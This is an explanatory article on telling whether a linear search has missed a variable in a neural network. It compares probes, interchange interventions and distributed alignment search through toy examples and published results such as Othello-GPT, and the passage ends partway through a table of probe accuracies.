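# How to Tell That a Linear Search Has Missed a Variable in a Neural Network

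## What do probes, interventions and behavior each measure?

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation (for text, one at each position), and the next layer computes its own activations from these. Interpretability researchers try to work out which quantities these vectors carry and which of those quantities the network uses to reach its answer. They usually state their guesses in terms of causal variables, which are intermediate quantities in a hypothesized algorithm for the task. One example is the carry digit in addition. Someone who adds 27 and 15 by hand gets 12 in the units column, writes down the 2 and carries the 1. A network that adds correctly may compute something like that carry, or it may get 42 another way.

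Researchers usually look for a causal variable along a single direction in the activation, or in a subspace spanned by a few directions. Much of the field assumes this will work. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They judge that a substantial fraction of these papers invoke the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it. They also list cases where it fails, including days of the week represented on a circle and numbers represented on a spiral.

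When a linear search finds nothing, it is hard to know why. The network may not represent the variable, the search may be badly set up (at the wrong layer, for example, or with a wrong guess about the algorithm), or the network may represent the variable in a form that no flat subspace captures. Probes, edits to the activations and the network's behavior all provide evidence about which explanation is right, but they measure different things.

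### Reading a variable from the activations

A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict a variable from activations while the network itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes one weighted sum per class,

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

where $h$ is the activation and the weights $w_c$ and offset $b_c$ come from training, and it predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes this comes down to one direction and a threshold along it. A nonlinear probe is anything more flexible, typically a small network with a hidden layer of its own. The probe gap is the accuracy of a trained nonlinear probe minus that of a trained linear probe on the same activations and labels.

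Probe accuracy measures how well a given kind of classifier can recover the variable from an activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that an arbitrarily powerful probe in effect measures mutual information, the statistical dependence between activation and variable. If an activation merely copies the digits 7 and 5, a strong enough probe can recover the carry by doing the addition itself, so high accuracy doesn't show that the network computed the carry. Restricting the probe to weighted sums partly prevents this.

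A probe can also recover information that the network doesn't use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Position*. If a probe on some layer predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both that layer's activation and the refusal.

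A probe and an intervention can give very different results for the same direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted a linear probe by ordinary least squares to predict people's birth years from the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked which decade the model predicted. The squared error against the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A direction trained for its effect on the output reduced this error to 6.4, but its error in predicting birth years was about ten times the probe's (0.69 against 0.067).

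The cause is a familiar weakness of least squares. Along each principal direction of the data, the probe's weight equals the covariance with the target divided by the variance, so a direction with almost no variance and a small accidental covariance gets a very large weight. A penalty on large weights mostly fixed this and brought the error to 7.1. Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored their Llama probes on the same 8,000 prompts, which overstates how well the unpenalized probe decodes. But they saw the same pattern in a toy transformer for which they had every possible input up to a fixed length, so sampling noise can't fully explain it. A linear probe that decodes well but has no effect when swapped may just be badly regularized.

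Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version in Gemma-2-9B, with a probe for whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Of the 100 features that best matched the probe's direction, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted, while deleting features only on the probe's list flipped 6%. When they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the figures were 12% and 8.5%, so the difference seems real but less clear than in the first test.

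### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention tests more directly whether the network uses a variable. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, replaces part of the base's activation with the same part of the source's, and lets the network finish. The researcher then checks whether the output matches what the hypothesized algorithm would produce after the same swap. For example, suppose the base is 27 + 15 and the source is 21 + 13, which has no carry. If the replaced part holds the carry and nothing else, the network should now answer 32, because it adds the base's digits but uses the source's carry of 0.

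When the replaced part is the whole activation at that site, the edit is a full-state swap. When it is a linear subspace, the edit is a subspace swap. For a single direction $v$ of length one, the edited activation is

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v,$$

with $h_b$ from the base and $h_s$ from the source.

Someone still has to find the right subspace. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, finds it by training. The method rotates both activations into new axes with an orthogonal matrix $R$, overwrites $k$ of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotates back:

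$$h' = R^{\top}\big((I-\Pi)\,R\,h_b + \Pi\,R\,h_s\big).$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps the $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The researcher fixes $k$ and the site in advance, and gradient descent adjusts only $R$ to make the network's output after the swap match the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. With $k = 1$ the formula reduces to the one for a single direction. The function that re-expresses the activation before the swap is called an alignment map; in standard DAS it is a rotation.

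The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\{\,N_{s \to b} = A_{s \to b}\,\}.$$

$P$ is the set of base and source pairs, and the bracketed term is 1 when the two outputs agree. $N_{s \to b}$ is the network's output after the swap, and $A_{s \to b}$ is the algorithm's output after the corresponding change to its variable.

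A small network in the DAS paper shows why the rotation matters. It computes the logical AND of two bits, and its two hidden neurons hold those bits rotated by 20 degrees. For the input (0, 1) the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94; for (1, 1) they hold 0.60 and 1.28. The network outputs "true" when the sum of the two neurons exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. If the first neuron stored the first bit, copying its value from (1, 1) into (0, 1) would switch that bit on and change the output to "true". Instead, the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the output stays "false". After the 20-degree rotation is undone, one coordinate equals the first bit exactly, and every swap works. A search limited to individual neurons therefore misses a variable that a search over rotations finds. A search limited to rotations can miss variables in the same way.

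### Watching what the network does

A network's behavior is the function from its inputs to its outputs. Behavior can show that the outputs depend on a variable. For example, a network that gets every sum right, with and without a carry, must be sensitive to whatever determines the carry. But behavior can't show where the network represents the variable, or whether it ever computes it as a separate quantity, because two networks can give the same output for every input and have completely different internals.

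In one DAS experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of objects match in kind, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. At least three algorithms solve this task perfectly, so behavior cannot distinguish them. The first works out whether each pair is equal and compares the results. The second works out equality for the left pair only and leaves the rest to the final step. The third carries the identity of the first object forward. Swaps at the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer could distinguish them, at least on the training data. At the largest subspace size tried there, the IIA was 100% for the first algorithm, 90% for the second and 52% for the third, where chance is about 50%.

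IIA equals ordinary accuracy when the base and source are the same input. It adds information only when they differ, so the choice of pairs and the definition of a correct output matter a lot.

### Two bits on one axis

People use "linear" to mean either that a linear probe can recover a variable or that swapping a subspace can change the variable and leave everything else alone. Lee and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between the formation of a representation (whether some weighted sum predicts the feature to within a set tolerance) and its use (whether a specified edit to the representation changes the output accordingly). They complain that the literature often conflates the two. The second sense is the one that matters for a failed swap, so a nonlinear encoding here is one where the network stores the variable in its activations but there is no linear subspace whose swap changes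 that variable alone.

A toy network whose activation is a single number illustrates all of this. Let $A$ and $B$ be two independent bits, each on half the time. $A$ sets the activation's sign, which is positive when $A$ is on and negative when it is off. $B$ sets its magnitude, which is 1 when $B$ is on and 3 when it is off.

| Activation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | off | off |
| −1 | off | on |
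| +1 | on | on |
| +3 | on | off |

The later layers output both bits, getting $A$ from the sign of $h$ and $B$ from whether its size is below 2. Both steps take only ordinary operations. For example, two rectified units give the size as $\max(h,0) + \max(-h,0)$.

A linear probe recovers $A$ perfectly with a threshold at zero. For $B$, the "on" points are −1 and +1 and the "off" points are −3 and +3, so both classes have mean zero. A difference-in-means probe, as in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), uses the vector from one class mean to the other as its direction, and here that vector is zero. More training won't help either. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, under any convex loss such as cross-entropy, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean. A constant guess is enough when the means are equal because a linear predictor's average loss on each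 class is at least its loss at the class mean, so always guessing its output at the shared mean does at least as well.

The theorem concerns loss, and accuracy can behave differently. A hand-placed threshold at +2, with "off" above it and "on" below, labels three of the four points correctly. So 75% accuracy from a linear classifier would not mean that three quarters of $B$ is linear. A nonlinear probe with access to $h^2$ separates the classes perfectly, because $h^2$ is 1 for "on" and 9 for "off". A linear probe that can only guess gets 50%, so the probe gap is 50 percentage points.

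The network outputs both bits correctly on all four inputs. In this toy network, the single number is the only path from input to output, so it must carry $B$. Real networks have many paths, so we can infer from correct behavior that the network as a whole carries the variable, but not that any particular site does.

Suppose we want to change $B$ alone, with a base of +1 (both bits on) and a source of −3 (both off). Given the base's $A$ and the source's $B$, the algorithm predicts $A$ on and $B$ off, which is the point +3. Swapping in the source's value along the axis gives −3 instead, so $B$ is right but $A$ is wrong. Over all 16 ordered pairs of base and source, the swap gets both bits right only in the 8 pairs where the two inputs agree on $A$. Its IIA is therefore 50%, the same as leaving the activation untouched, since the base's $B$ already matches the source's half the time. But someone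 who scored the same swap on $B$ alone would get 16 out of 16 and report a perfect linear variable.

No linear subspace can change $B$ alone, even if the number sits inside a wider activation whose other coordinates are constant and have no effect on the output. Swapping any subspace of that activation, whatever its dimension or angle, moves the number some fraction of the way from the base's value to the source's. With a base of +1 and a source of −3, the result lies between those two values and never reaches +3. A search can still score above the floor, because a swap that moves the number between half and three quarters of the way gets 10 of the 16 pairs right, or 62.5%. That score depends on where the thresholds fall and is not evidence that $B$ is partly linear.

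What does work is to keep the base's sign and take the source's size,

$$h' = \operatorname{sign}(h_b)\,|h_s|,$$

which succeeds on every pair. This is still an interchange intervention. It uses an alignment map that turns the number into a sign and a size, swaps the size, and maps back. The definition in the DAS paper already allows any invertible function in place of the rotation, and in *Causal Abstraction* Geiger and colleagues expect that some networks will require it, citing the "onion" codes of certain recurrent networks. That freedom has a price, since, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, a map with no restrictions can fit practically any algorithm to any network.

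A linear probe recovers $A$ without error, but a subspace swap can't change $A$ alone. With a base of +3 and a source of −1, the right answer is −3, but every swap again lands between −1 and +3. $A$ is therefore linear only in the sense that a probe measures. When $B$ is scored by itself, a swap succeeds even though a linear probe fails.

### Patterns of agreement and disagreement

A successful swap needs to be interpreted as carefully as a failed one. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, goes through a three-neuron example that critics of DAS devised. The network outputs its input $x$ unchanged. Its neurons hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is zero times the first, plus twice the second, plus the third, so normally only the third neuron contributes to the output. Swapping along the diagonal between the first two neurons, with a source value $x'$, changes the second neuron from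 0 to $(x'-x)/2$. The output becomes $(x'-x) + x = x'$, exactly as if the swap had found the variable, but the change came through a route that the network does not use on ordinary inputs. The two sides disagree about whether to call this an "illusion". The inventors of DAS replied that such directions follow from how networks work and that a causal method ought to find them.

A swap can also succeed when the swapped subspace holds something other than the named variable. In a second DAS experiment, the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. Swapping the supposed variable "this word entails that word" reached an IIA of 100%. Geiger and colleagues then showed that the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words. Later layers could work out the relation from these identities.

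Whether probes and interventions disagree can also depend on the layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) covers two models trained on images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the full activation scored at ceiling at every layer, largely because the two tasks it had to tell apart used different words. Interventions, however, had their effect mainly around layer 5. In part of the other model, BAGEL, probes succeeded only at certain layers, and swapping a single direction had no effect.

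The table below lists the combinations. It omits the case where a linear probe succeeds and a nonlinear probe fails, because a nonlinear probe can compute anything a linear one can, so that result points to a training problem. "Output depends on it" means the network's behavior varies with the variable as the task requires. In practice, success and failure are matters of degree. For example, even the best direction for birth years in Llama-2-7B only halved the error.

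| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Output depends on it | Subspace swap | Candidate explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | yes | succeeds | The subspace holds the variable and the network uses it; the subspace holds the variable's ingredients; the swap works through a normally silent route |
| succeeds | succeeds | yes | fails | The probe found a direction the network does not use; the variable shares its subspace with another, like *A* above; the network uses it at another site; the search for the subspace fell short |
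| fails | succeeds | yes | succeeds | The score ignores other variables that the swap also changed, as with *B* scored alone; the subspace holds ingredients that later layers combine; the linear probe had poor training |
| fails | succeeds | yes | fails | Nonlinear encoding; the nonlinear probe computes the variable itself from copied inputs; the network follows a different algorithm; wrong site, wrong subspace size or poor training |
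| fails | fails | yes | succeeds | The probes had too little data or wrong labels; the subspace is so large that the swap replaces nearly the whole state; the swap works through a normally silent route |
| fails | fails | yes | fails | The variable is at another site or spread over several; the network solves the task without it; the code is too intricate for these probes |
| either | either | no | succeeds | The swap triggers a route that ordinary inputs leave silent; the behavioral test never varied the variable properly; a large search space let training find an accidental effect |
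| succeeds | succeeds | no | fails | The activation carries the variable and the network ignores it; the variable correlates with something else in the inputs |
| fails | succeeds | no | fails | The nonlinear probe computes or memorizes the labels; the activation carries the variable in nonlinear form and the network ignores it |
| fails | fails | no | fails | The network does not hold the variable; every test was too weak or aimed at the wrong site |

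## What does a gap between linear and nonlinear probe accuracy show?

A positive probe gap means that some nonlinear function of the activation predicts the variable better than any weighted sum the researcher trained. It doesn't show whether the network computed that function or the probe did. Suppose an activation holds copies of two input bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the variable is whether they match. The matching cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the others are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and both groups have mean zero. A linear probe can't beat a constant guess, for the same reason as with bit *B* in the toy network above, while a nonlinear probe only has to multiply the two numbers. The gap is 50 percentage points in both cases, even though the toy network used *B* to produce its output and this network may never compare its two bits.

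Linear probes can also do some computation themselves. The carry from two units digits is 1 exactly when the digits add up to 10 or more, so a linear probe can recover it from copies of the digits by taking a weighted sum and applying a threshold.

The size of a gap also depends on how the probes are trained and which labels they predict, not just on the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. Their simplest probe was bilinear, meaning that its score is linear in each of the two words' activations. With default settings, a probe with two hidden layers was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the bilinear probe (93.9% against 89.0%). With the same activations and labels but settings chosen to limit memorization, the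 difference shrank to 1.8 points, and a probe with one hidden layer went from 3.3 points above the bilinear probe to 0.5 below it. Changing the labels can also close a gap, as happened with a network trained on the board game Othello.

### Information and usable information

The amount of information in an activation can't settle the matter. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assume that a language model never gives two different sentences the same activation, which is plausible for vectors of real numbers. Some function then leads from the activation back to the sentence. Processing can't add information, so for a label $T$, a sentence $S$ and an activation $R$,

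$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;S),$$

and the two quantities are equal. If the input fully determines a variable, as it does a carry, a perfect nonlinear probe would score 100% at every layer of every such network, trained or not. The probe gap would then simply be the linear probe's error rate.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to estimate information should use the most accurate probe they can train. They also accepted that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network, and that many researchers care about how easy the information is to extract, but they did not define ease of extraction. Their measurements show that real probes fall short of perfect. In theory, the activations of multilingual BERT hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's fixed word vectors, which ignore context. Yet in six of 11 languages, the best of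 50 probes extracted slightly less information from BERT than from fastText. The difference in Turkish was 0.13 bits.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that depends on the reader. One of their examples is an encrypted message. It carries as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text does, but a reader with limited computing power can't use it until someone decrypts it. To capture this, they fix a set $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors and ask how well the best of them can do:

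$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to label $y$ given $x$, the infimum is the lowest average loss that predictors in the set can reach or approach, and $\varnothing$ stands for no input. If the set contains every function, $I_{\mathcal V}$ is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear probes, $I_{\mathcal V}$ is the information that a linear probe can use.

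This gives the probe gap a precise counterpart. Let $\mathcal L$ be the linear probes and $\mathcal N$ a larger set that contains them. Without any input, both sets can do no better than the label frequencies, so

$$I_{\mathcal N}(h\to Y)-I_{\mathcal L}(h\to Y)=H_{\mathcal L}(Y\mid h)-H_{\mathcal N}(Y\mid h)\ge 0.$$

The difference can't be negative, because the larger set includes every predictor in the smaller one. So if a trained nonlinear probe has a higher loss than a linear one, either training didn't find the best predictor in its family or the family doesn't contain the linear probes. For *B* in the toy network, linear probes recover 0 bits and probes with access to $h^2$ recover the full 1 bit. But the two copied bits give the same figures for probes that can multiply, so the gap doesn't show whether the network or the probe computed the variable.

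One remedy is to subtract what the probe could have worked out from the input. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) trains one probe on a baseline, such as a word's fixed embedding, and another on the baseline together with the activation, then subtracts the first probe's performance from the second's. The paper tested this with linear probes for parts of speech on ELMo. Probing the embedding and the activation separately gave the first layer 0.20 bits more than the embedding and the second layer 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the embedding already supplied. The method fails when the probe is flexible enough to compute the variable from the baseline, because the activation then adds nothing, even if the network did compute the variable.

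### Control labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tested for memorization by giving each distinct word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and keeping that tag for every occurrence of the word. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on such control labels.

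On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random control tags, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real tags but 21.6 on the control tags. Cutting it to 10 units barely changed accuracy on the real tags (97.2%) and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

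Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorization is a real part of knowing a language. They also pointed out that the best possible solver of a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gets labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on control tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone, because activations can also change it by making word identity easier or harder to recover.

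A more serious limit for our purposes is that control labels detect memorization by the probe but not computation. A probe that multiplies two copied bits will be right on inputs it has never seen, but it can't predict random labels for new inputs, so its selectivity is as high as it can be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property, but that inference is too strong for a flexible probe.

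### Complexity curves and description length

A researcher can plot how accuracy changes with probe complexity instead of picking one probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) keep only the probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and compare the resulting curves. They argue that optimizing accuracy or simplicity alone gives silly results, because the most accurate probe mostly measures what is in the sentence, and the best representation for very simple probes is a one-hot code, which records only the word's identity. On part-of-speech labeling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity.

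One of their complexity measures is how well a probe can fit its training data when the labels are shuffled. This measure applies to probes of any architecture, so linear and nonlinear probes can be compared on the same plot. On part-of-speech and dependency labels, simple probes did as well as complex ones, so there was hardly any gap. Where a gap does exist, a jump in accuracy at the first small nonlinear probe, followed by a plateau, is better evidence of a simple nonlinear code than accuracy that rises gradually with every added unit.

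Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, put accuracy and effort into a single number. Imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to compress the next block. The total cost in bits is

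$$L = m\log_2 K+\sum_{j=2}^{B}\ \sum_{i\in\text{block }j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j(y_i\mid h_i)}.$$

Each of the $m$ labels in the first of the $B$ blocks takes $\log_2 K$ bits to encode, where $K$ is the number of classes. For each later block $j$, $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it, and a label $y_i$ takes few bits if $q_j$ assigns it high probability given its activation $h_i$. The total code is therefore short when the probe predicts the labels well after training on only a few blocks.

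Measuring description length can reverse a conclusion based on accuracy. On ELMo's embedding layer, which has no access to context, a probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on control tags. Many words' part of speech is ambiguous without context, whereas each word's control tag is fixed. But the real tags had a description length of 173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the control tags. At this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks incorrectly in 8 of 10 probe settings, while description length ranked them correctly in all 10.

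The natural test for a probe gap is whether the nonlinear probe gives the shorter total code. The result still depends on the choice of probe family and, as Pimentel and colleagues note in *Pareto Probing*, on what the researcher decides in advance to count as simple. A representation that only holds two copied bits would also pass this test, because a small nonlinear probe can learn to compare them from few examples.

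### A measurement across 25 models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared linear and nonlinear probes on a much larger scale. They studied 25 language models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, including BERT, GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They used 19 models for English text and six each for Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The probes used the activation at a word's last token to predict the word's lemma (the dictionary form, such as *walk* for *walked*) and its inflection (such as plural or past tense).

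The linear probe was ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The nonlinear probe had one hidden layer of 64 units and was trained with cross-entropy loss. Li and Subramani made the control labels by giving each word form a random class. They found that inflection stays easy to read linearly at all depths, with accuracy above 90% in most cases, while lemma accuracy falls in deeper layers. They also shifted activations from one inflection to another, but they measured the result with their own linear probe instead of the models' output, so the experiment doesn't show that the models use those directions.

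Their "linear separability gap" is a difference in selectivity at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{Gap}_\ell = \text{Sel}_\ell^{\text{nonlinear}} - \text{Sel}_\ell^{\text{linear}}.$$

This equals the ordinary probe gap minus the same gap on the control labels. It is negative whenever the extra flexibility helps more with random labels than with real ones. Lemmas halfway up BERT-Base are a good example (the control accuracies follow by subtraction):

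| | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real lemmas | 66.5% | 80.8% | +14.3 |
| Accuracy on control labels | 53.1% | 73.9% | +20.8 |
| Selectivity | 13.4 | 6.9 | −6.5 |

A probe gap of 14.3 points becomes a selectivity gap of −6.5. Li and Subramani found negative selectivity gaps for lemmas in most models and languages, and concluded that some of the nonlinear probe's extra accuracy comes from memorization rather than linguistic structure.

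That may be right, but the sign of the gap is weak evidence for it. In the BERT-Base example, the nonlinear probe cut the error rate by 43% on the real labels and by 44% on the control labels, so selectivity shrank mainly because both scores moved closer to 100%. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B's layers, the nonlinear probe raised lemma accuracy from 61.0% to 90.1%, which cut errors by about 75%, compared with 62% for the control labels. The selectivity gap was still −2.1 points, even though the nonlinear probe cut errors by a larger proportion on the real lemmas.

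Selectivity is also hard to interpret for lemmas. The English data contain 7,848 lemmas and 11,720 word forms, so predicting a lemma largely means recognizing a form and remembering its label. The Chinese data contain 11,184 lemmas and 11,237 forms, which makes the real task nearly the same as the control task. Linear probes on the Chinese data had a selectivity of almost exactly zero, even where they predicted 98% of lemmas correctly.

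Turkish was the exception, with positive selectivity gaps for lemmas in several model families. Li and Subramani interpret these gaps as additional selective signal that a nonlinear probe can extract. But the nonlinear probe was less accurate than the linear one at every depth they tabulated, in all six models. A quarter of the way through the layers of Goldfish, a small model trained only on Turkish, the linear probe scored 97.3% with a selectivity of 0.8 points, and the nonlinear probe scored 53.6% with a selectivity of 18.5. The selectivity gap is +17.7 points because the nonlinear probe fell far below the linear one on the real labels and even further below it on the random ones.

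The likely cause is training, since Turkish had the smallest dataset, with 20,881 words against 54,816 for English. A probe with 64 hidden units also can't reproduce every linear probe, because it has to compress the activation into 64 numbers before choosing among thousands of lemmas. A nonlinear probe can do everything a linear one can only if its hidden layer is wide enough. The Turkish result is therefore not evidence of a nonlinear encoding.

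### Should we distrust flexible probes?

The case against flexible probes is that they can memorize labels and can build variables by combining information that the network never combined. Hewitt and Liang found a possible example of the second problem. Their nonlinear probe often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspect that it combined separate signs of plurality and of being a proper noun, which a linear probe is less able to do. The nonlinear probe's overall accuracy was no worse than the linear probe's, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

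The reply is that a researcher who allows only linear probes has assumed that the network encodes the variable linearly, which is the question at issue. Pimentel and colleagues point out in *Pareto Probing* that a linear probe presupposes information in a flat subspace, whereas BERT often places a word's position in the sentence on a spiral. Training does not directly push a network to make its intermediate quantities linearly separable, and because later layers are nonlinear, they can use codes that no linear probe can read. Hewitt and Liang found that the most accurate dependency probes were nonlinear even after tuning for selectivity, and concluded that a bilinear function misses some of the syntactic information in ELMo.

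The reply seems decisive for someone who wants to know whether a linear search missed a variable, because linear probes alone can never detect a nonlinear encoding. But it doesn't justify using the largest probe available. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the variable. A linear probe with $h^2$ as one extra input tests one such hypothesis for *B*. This probe has little capacity to memorize, and if it succeeds, we learn something about the form of the encoding.

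### What a sound measurement needs

The linear and nonlinear probes should be trained with the same loss and data splits, and tuned with equal effort. Li and Subramani's comparison changes the loss from squared error to cross-entropy as well as making the probe nonlinear, and either change could affect the score. The nonlinear probe should also be able to represent any linear probe, for instance through a direct connection from the activation to the output. If it then scores lower than the linear probe, that suggests a problem with training or overfitting rather than a property of the network.

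Probes have to be tested on inputs whose labels they can't have memorized. A random split of word occurrences doesn't ensure this, because the same words appear in both the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang note that control accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest. If no test word occurs in training, every probe is at chance on the control labels, and the difference in selectivity between two probes equals their difference in accuracy. For lemmas, one could train on *walk* and *walks* and test on *walked*. Even with such a split, a probe can still compute the variable from the features that determine it.

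A randomly initialized network helps with that problem because it passes on its inputs without having learned to combine them. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's trained word embeddings through untrained recurrent layers. On dependencies, the accuracy gap between the bilinear probe and the probe with one hidden layer was 6.6 points for the untrained layers, 5.0 for ELMo's second layer and about 3 for its first. So a gap of several points can appear where the layers have learned nothing, and the trained layers here had smaller gaps. Accuracy alone may hide the difference between trained and untrained networks. Voita and Titov got 97.8% part-of-speech accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a random version, but the code lengths differed more, at 192 and 294 kilobits.

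A learning curve shows whether more data would change the gap. Voita and Titov trained probes on growing portions of their data, from 0.1% up to the whole set. If the linear probe is still improving when trained on the full set, the gap may come from a shortage of examples. If the nonlinear probe pulls ahead only when trained on almost all the data, memorization is a likely explanation. An early lead that persists suggests a real regularity, though the probe, rather than the network, may still be computing the variable.

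The last requirement is a metric that common labels can't dominate. For inflection in BERT-Base, Li and Subramani's two probes differ by less than one percentage point in overall accuracy at every depth they tabulate. On superlatives, averaged over layers, the linear probe scores 75.9% and the nonlinear probe 93.9%. The test set has only 52 superlatives, so this 18-point gap barely affects overall accuracy. The gap may come from how the linear probe handles rare classes rather than from a nonlinear code, but a researcher who looks only at overall accuracy would miss it.

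With two classes, a probe can be scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, however rare the positives are. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses AUROC to measure selectivity. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

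## When does a probe gap mislead?

A probe gap can pass the standard controls and still mislead readers about how a network stores the information it uses. The gap can also be close to zero for a variable that the network never uses. The best-documented mistake of this kind involves a board game.

### Black or white, mine or yours

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of moves. The training data didn't show the board, but only 0.01% of the model's top predictions for the next move were illegal.

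Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer. After the seventh layer, the error rate was 22.2% for a linear probe and 1.7% for a probe with one hidden layer. The gap was 20.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points at the same layer of a randomly initialized copy. So the nonlinear probe wasn't just computing the board from a list of moves.

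They also tested whether the model used this information. They chose one disc to flip in a position and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board. They did this at every layer from the fourth to the last, since later layers otherwise draw on traces of the old board. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 ordinary positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in 1,000 positions that legal play can't reach. They concluded that the representation of the board appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

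The probe gap, the random baseline and the edits all seemed to support that conclusion. But in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda traced the linear probes' failure to the labels. On odd-numbered moves, one neuron in layer 5 responded when D1 held a white disc and E2 held a black one, and on even-numbered moves it responded when the colors were swapped. The model predicts moves for both players, so this neuron was detecting an opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's disc on E2.

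Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled every square as empty, "mine" (held by the player to move) or "yours", and trained new linear probes on the same model. These are some of their accuracies:

| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
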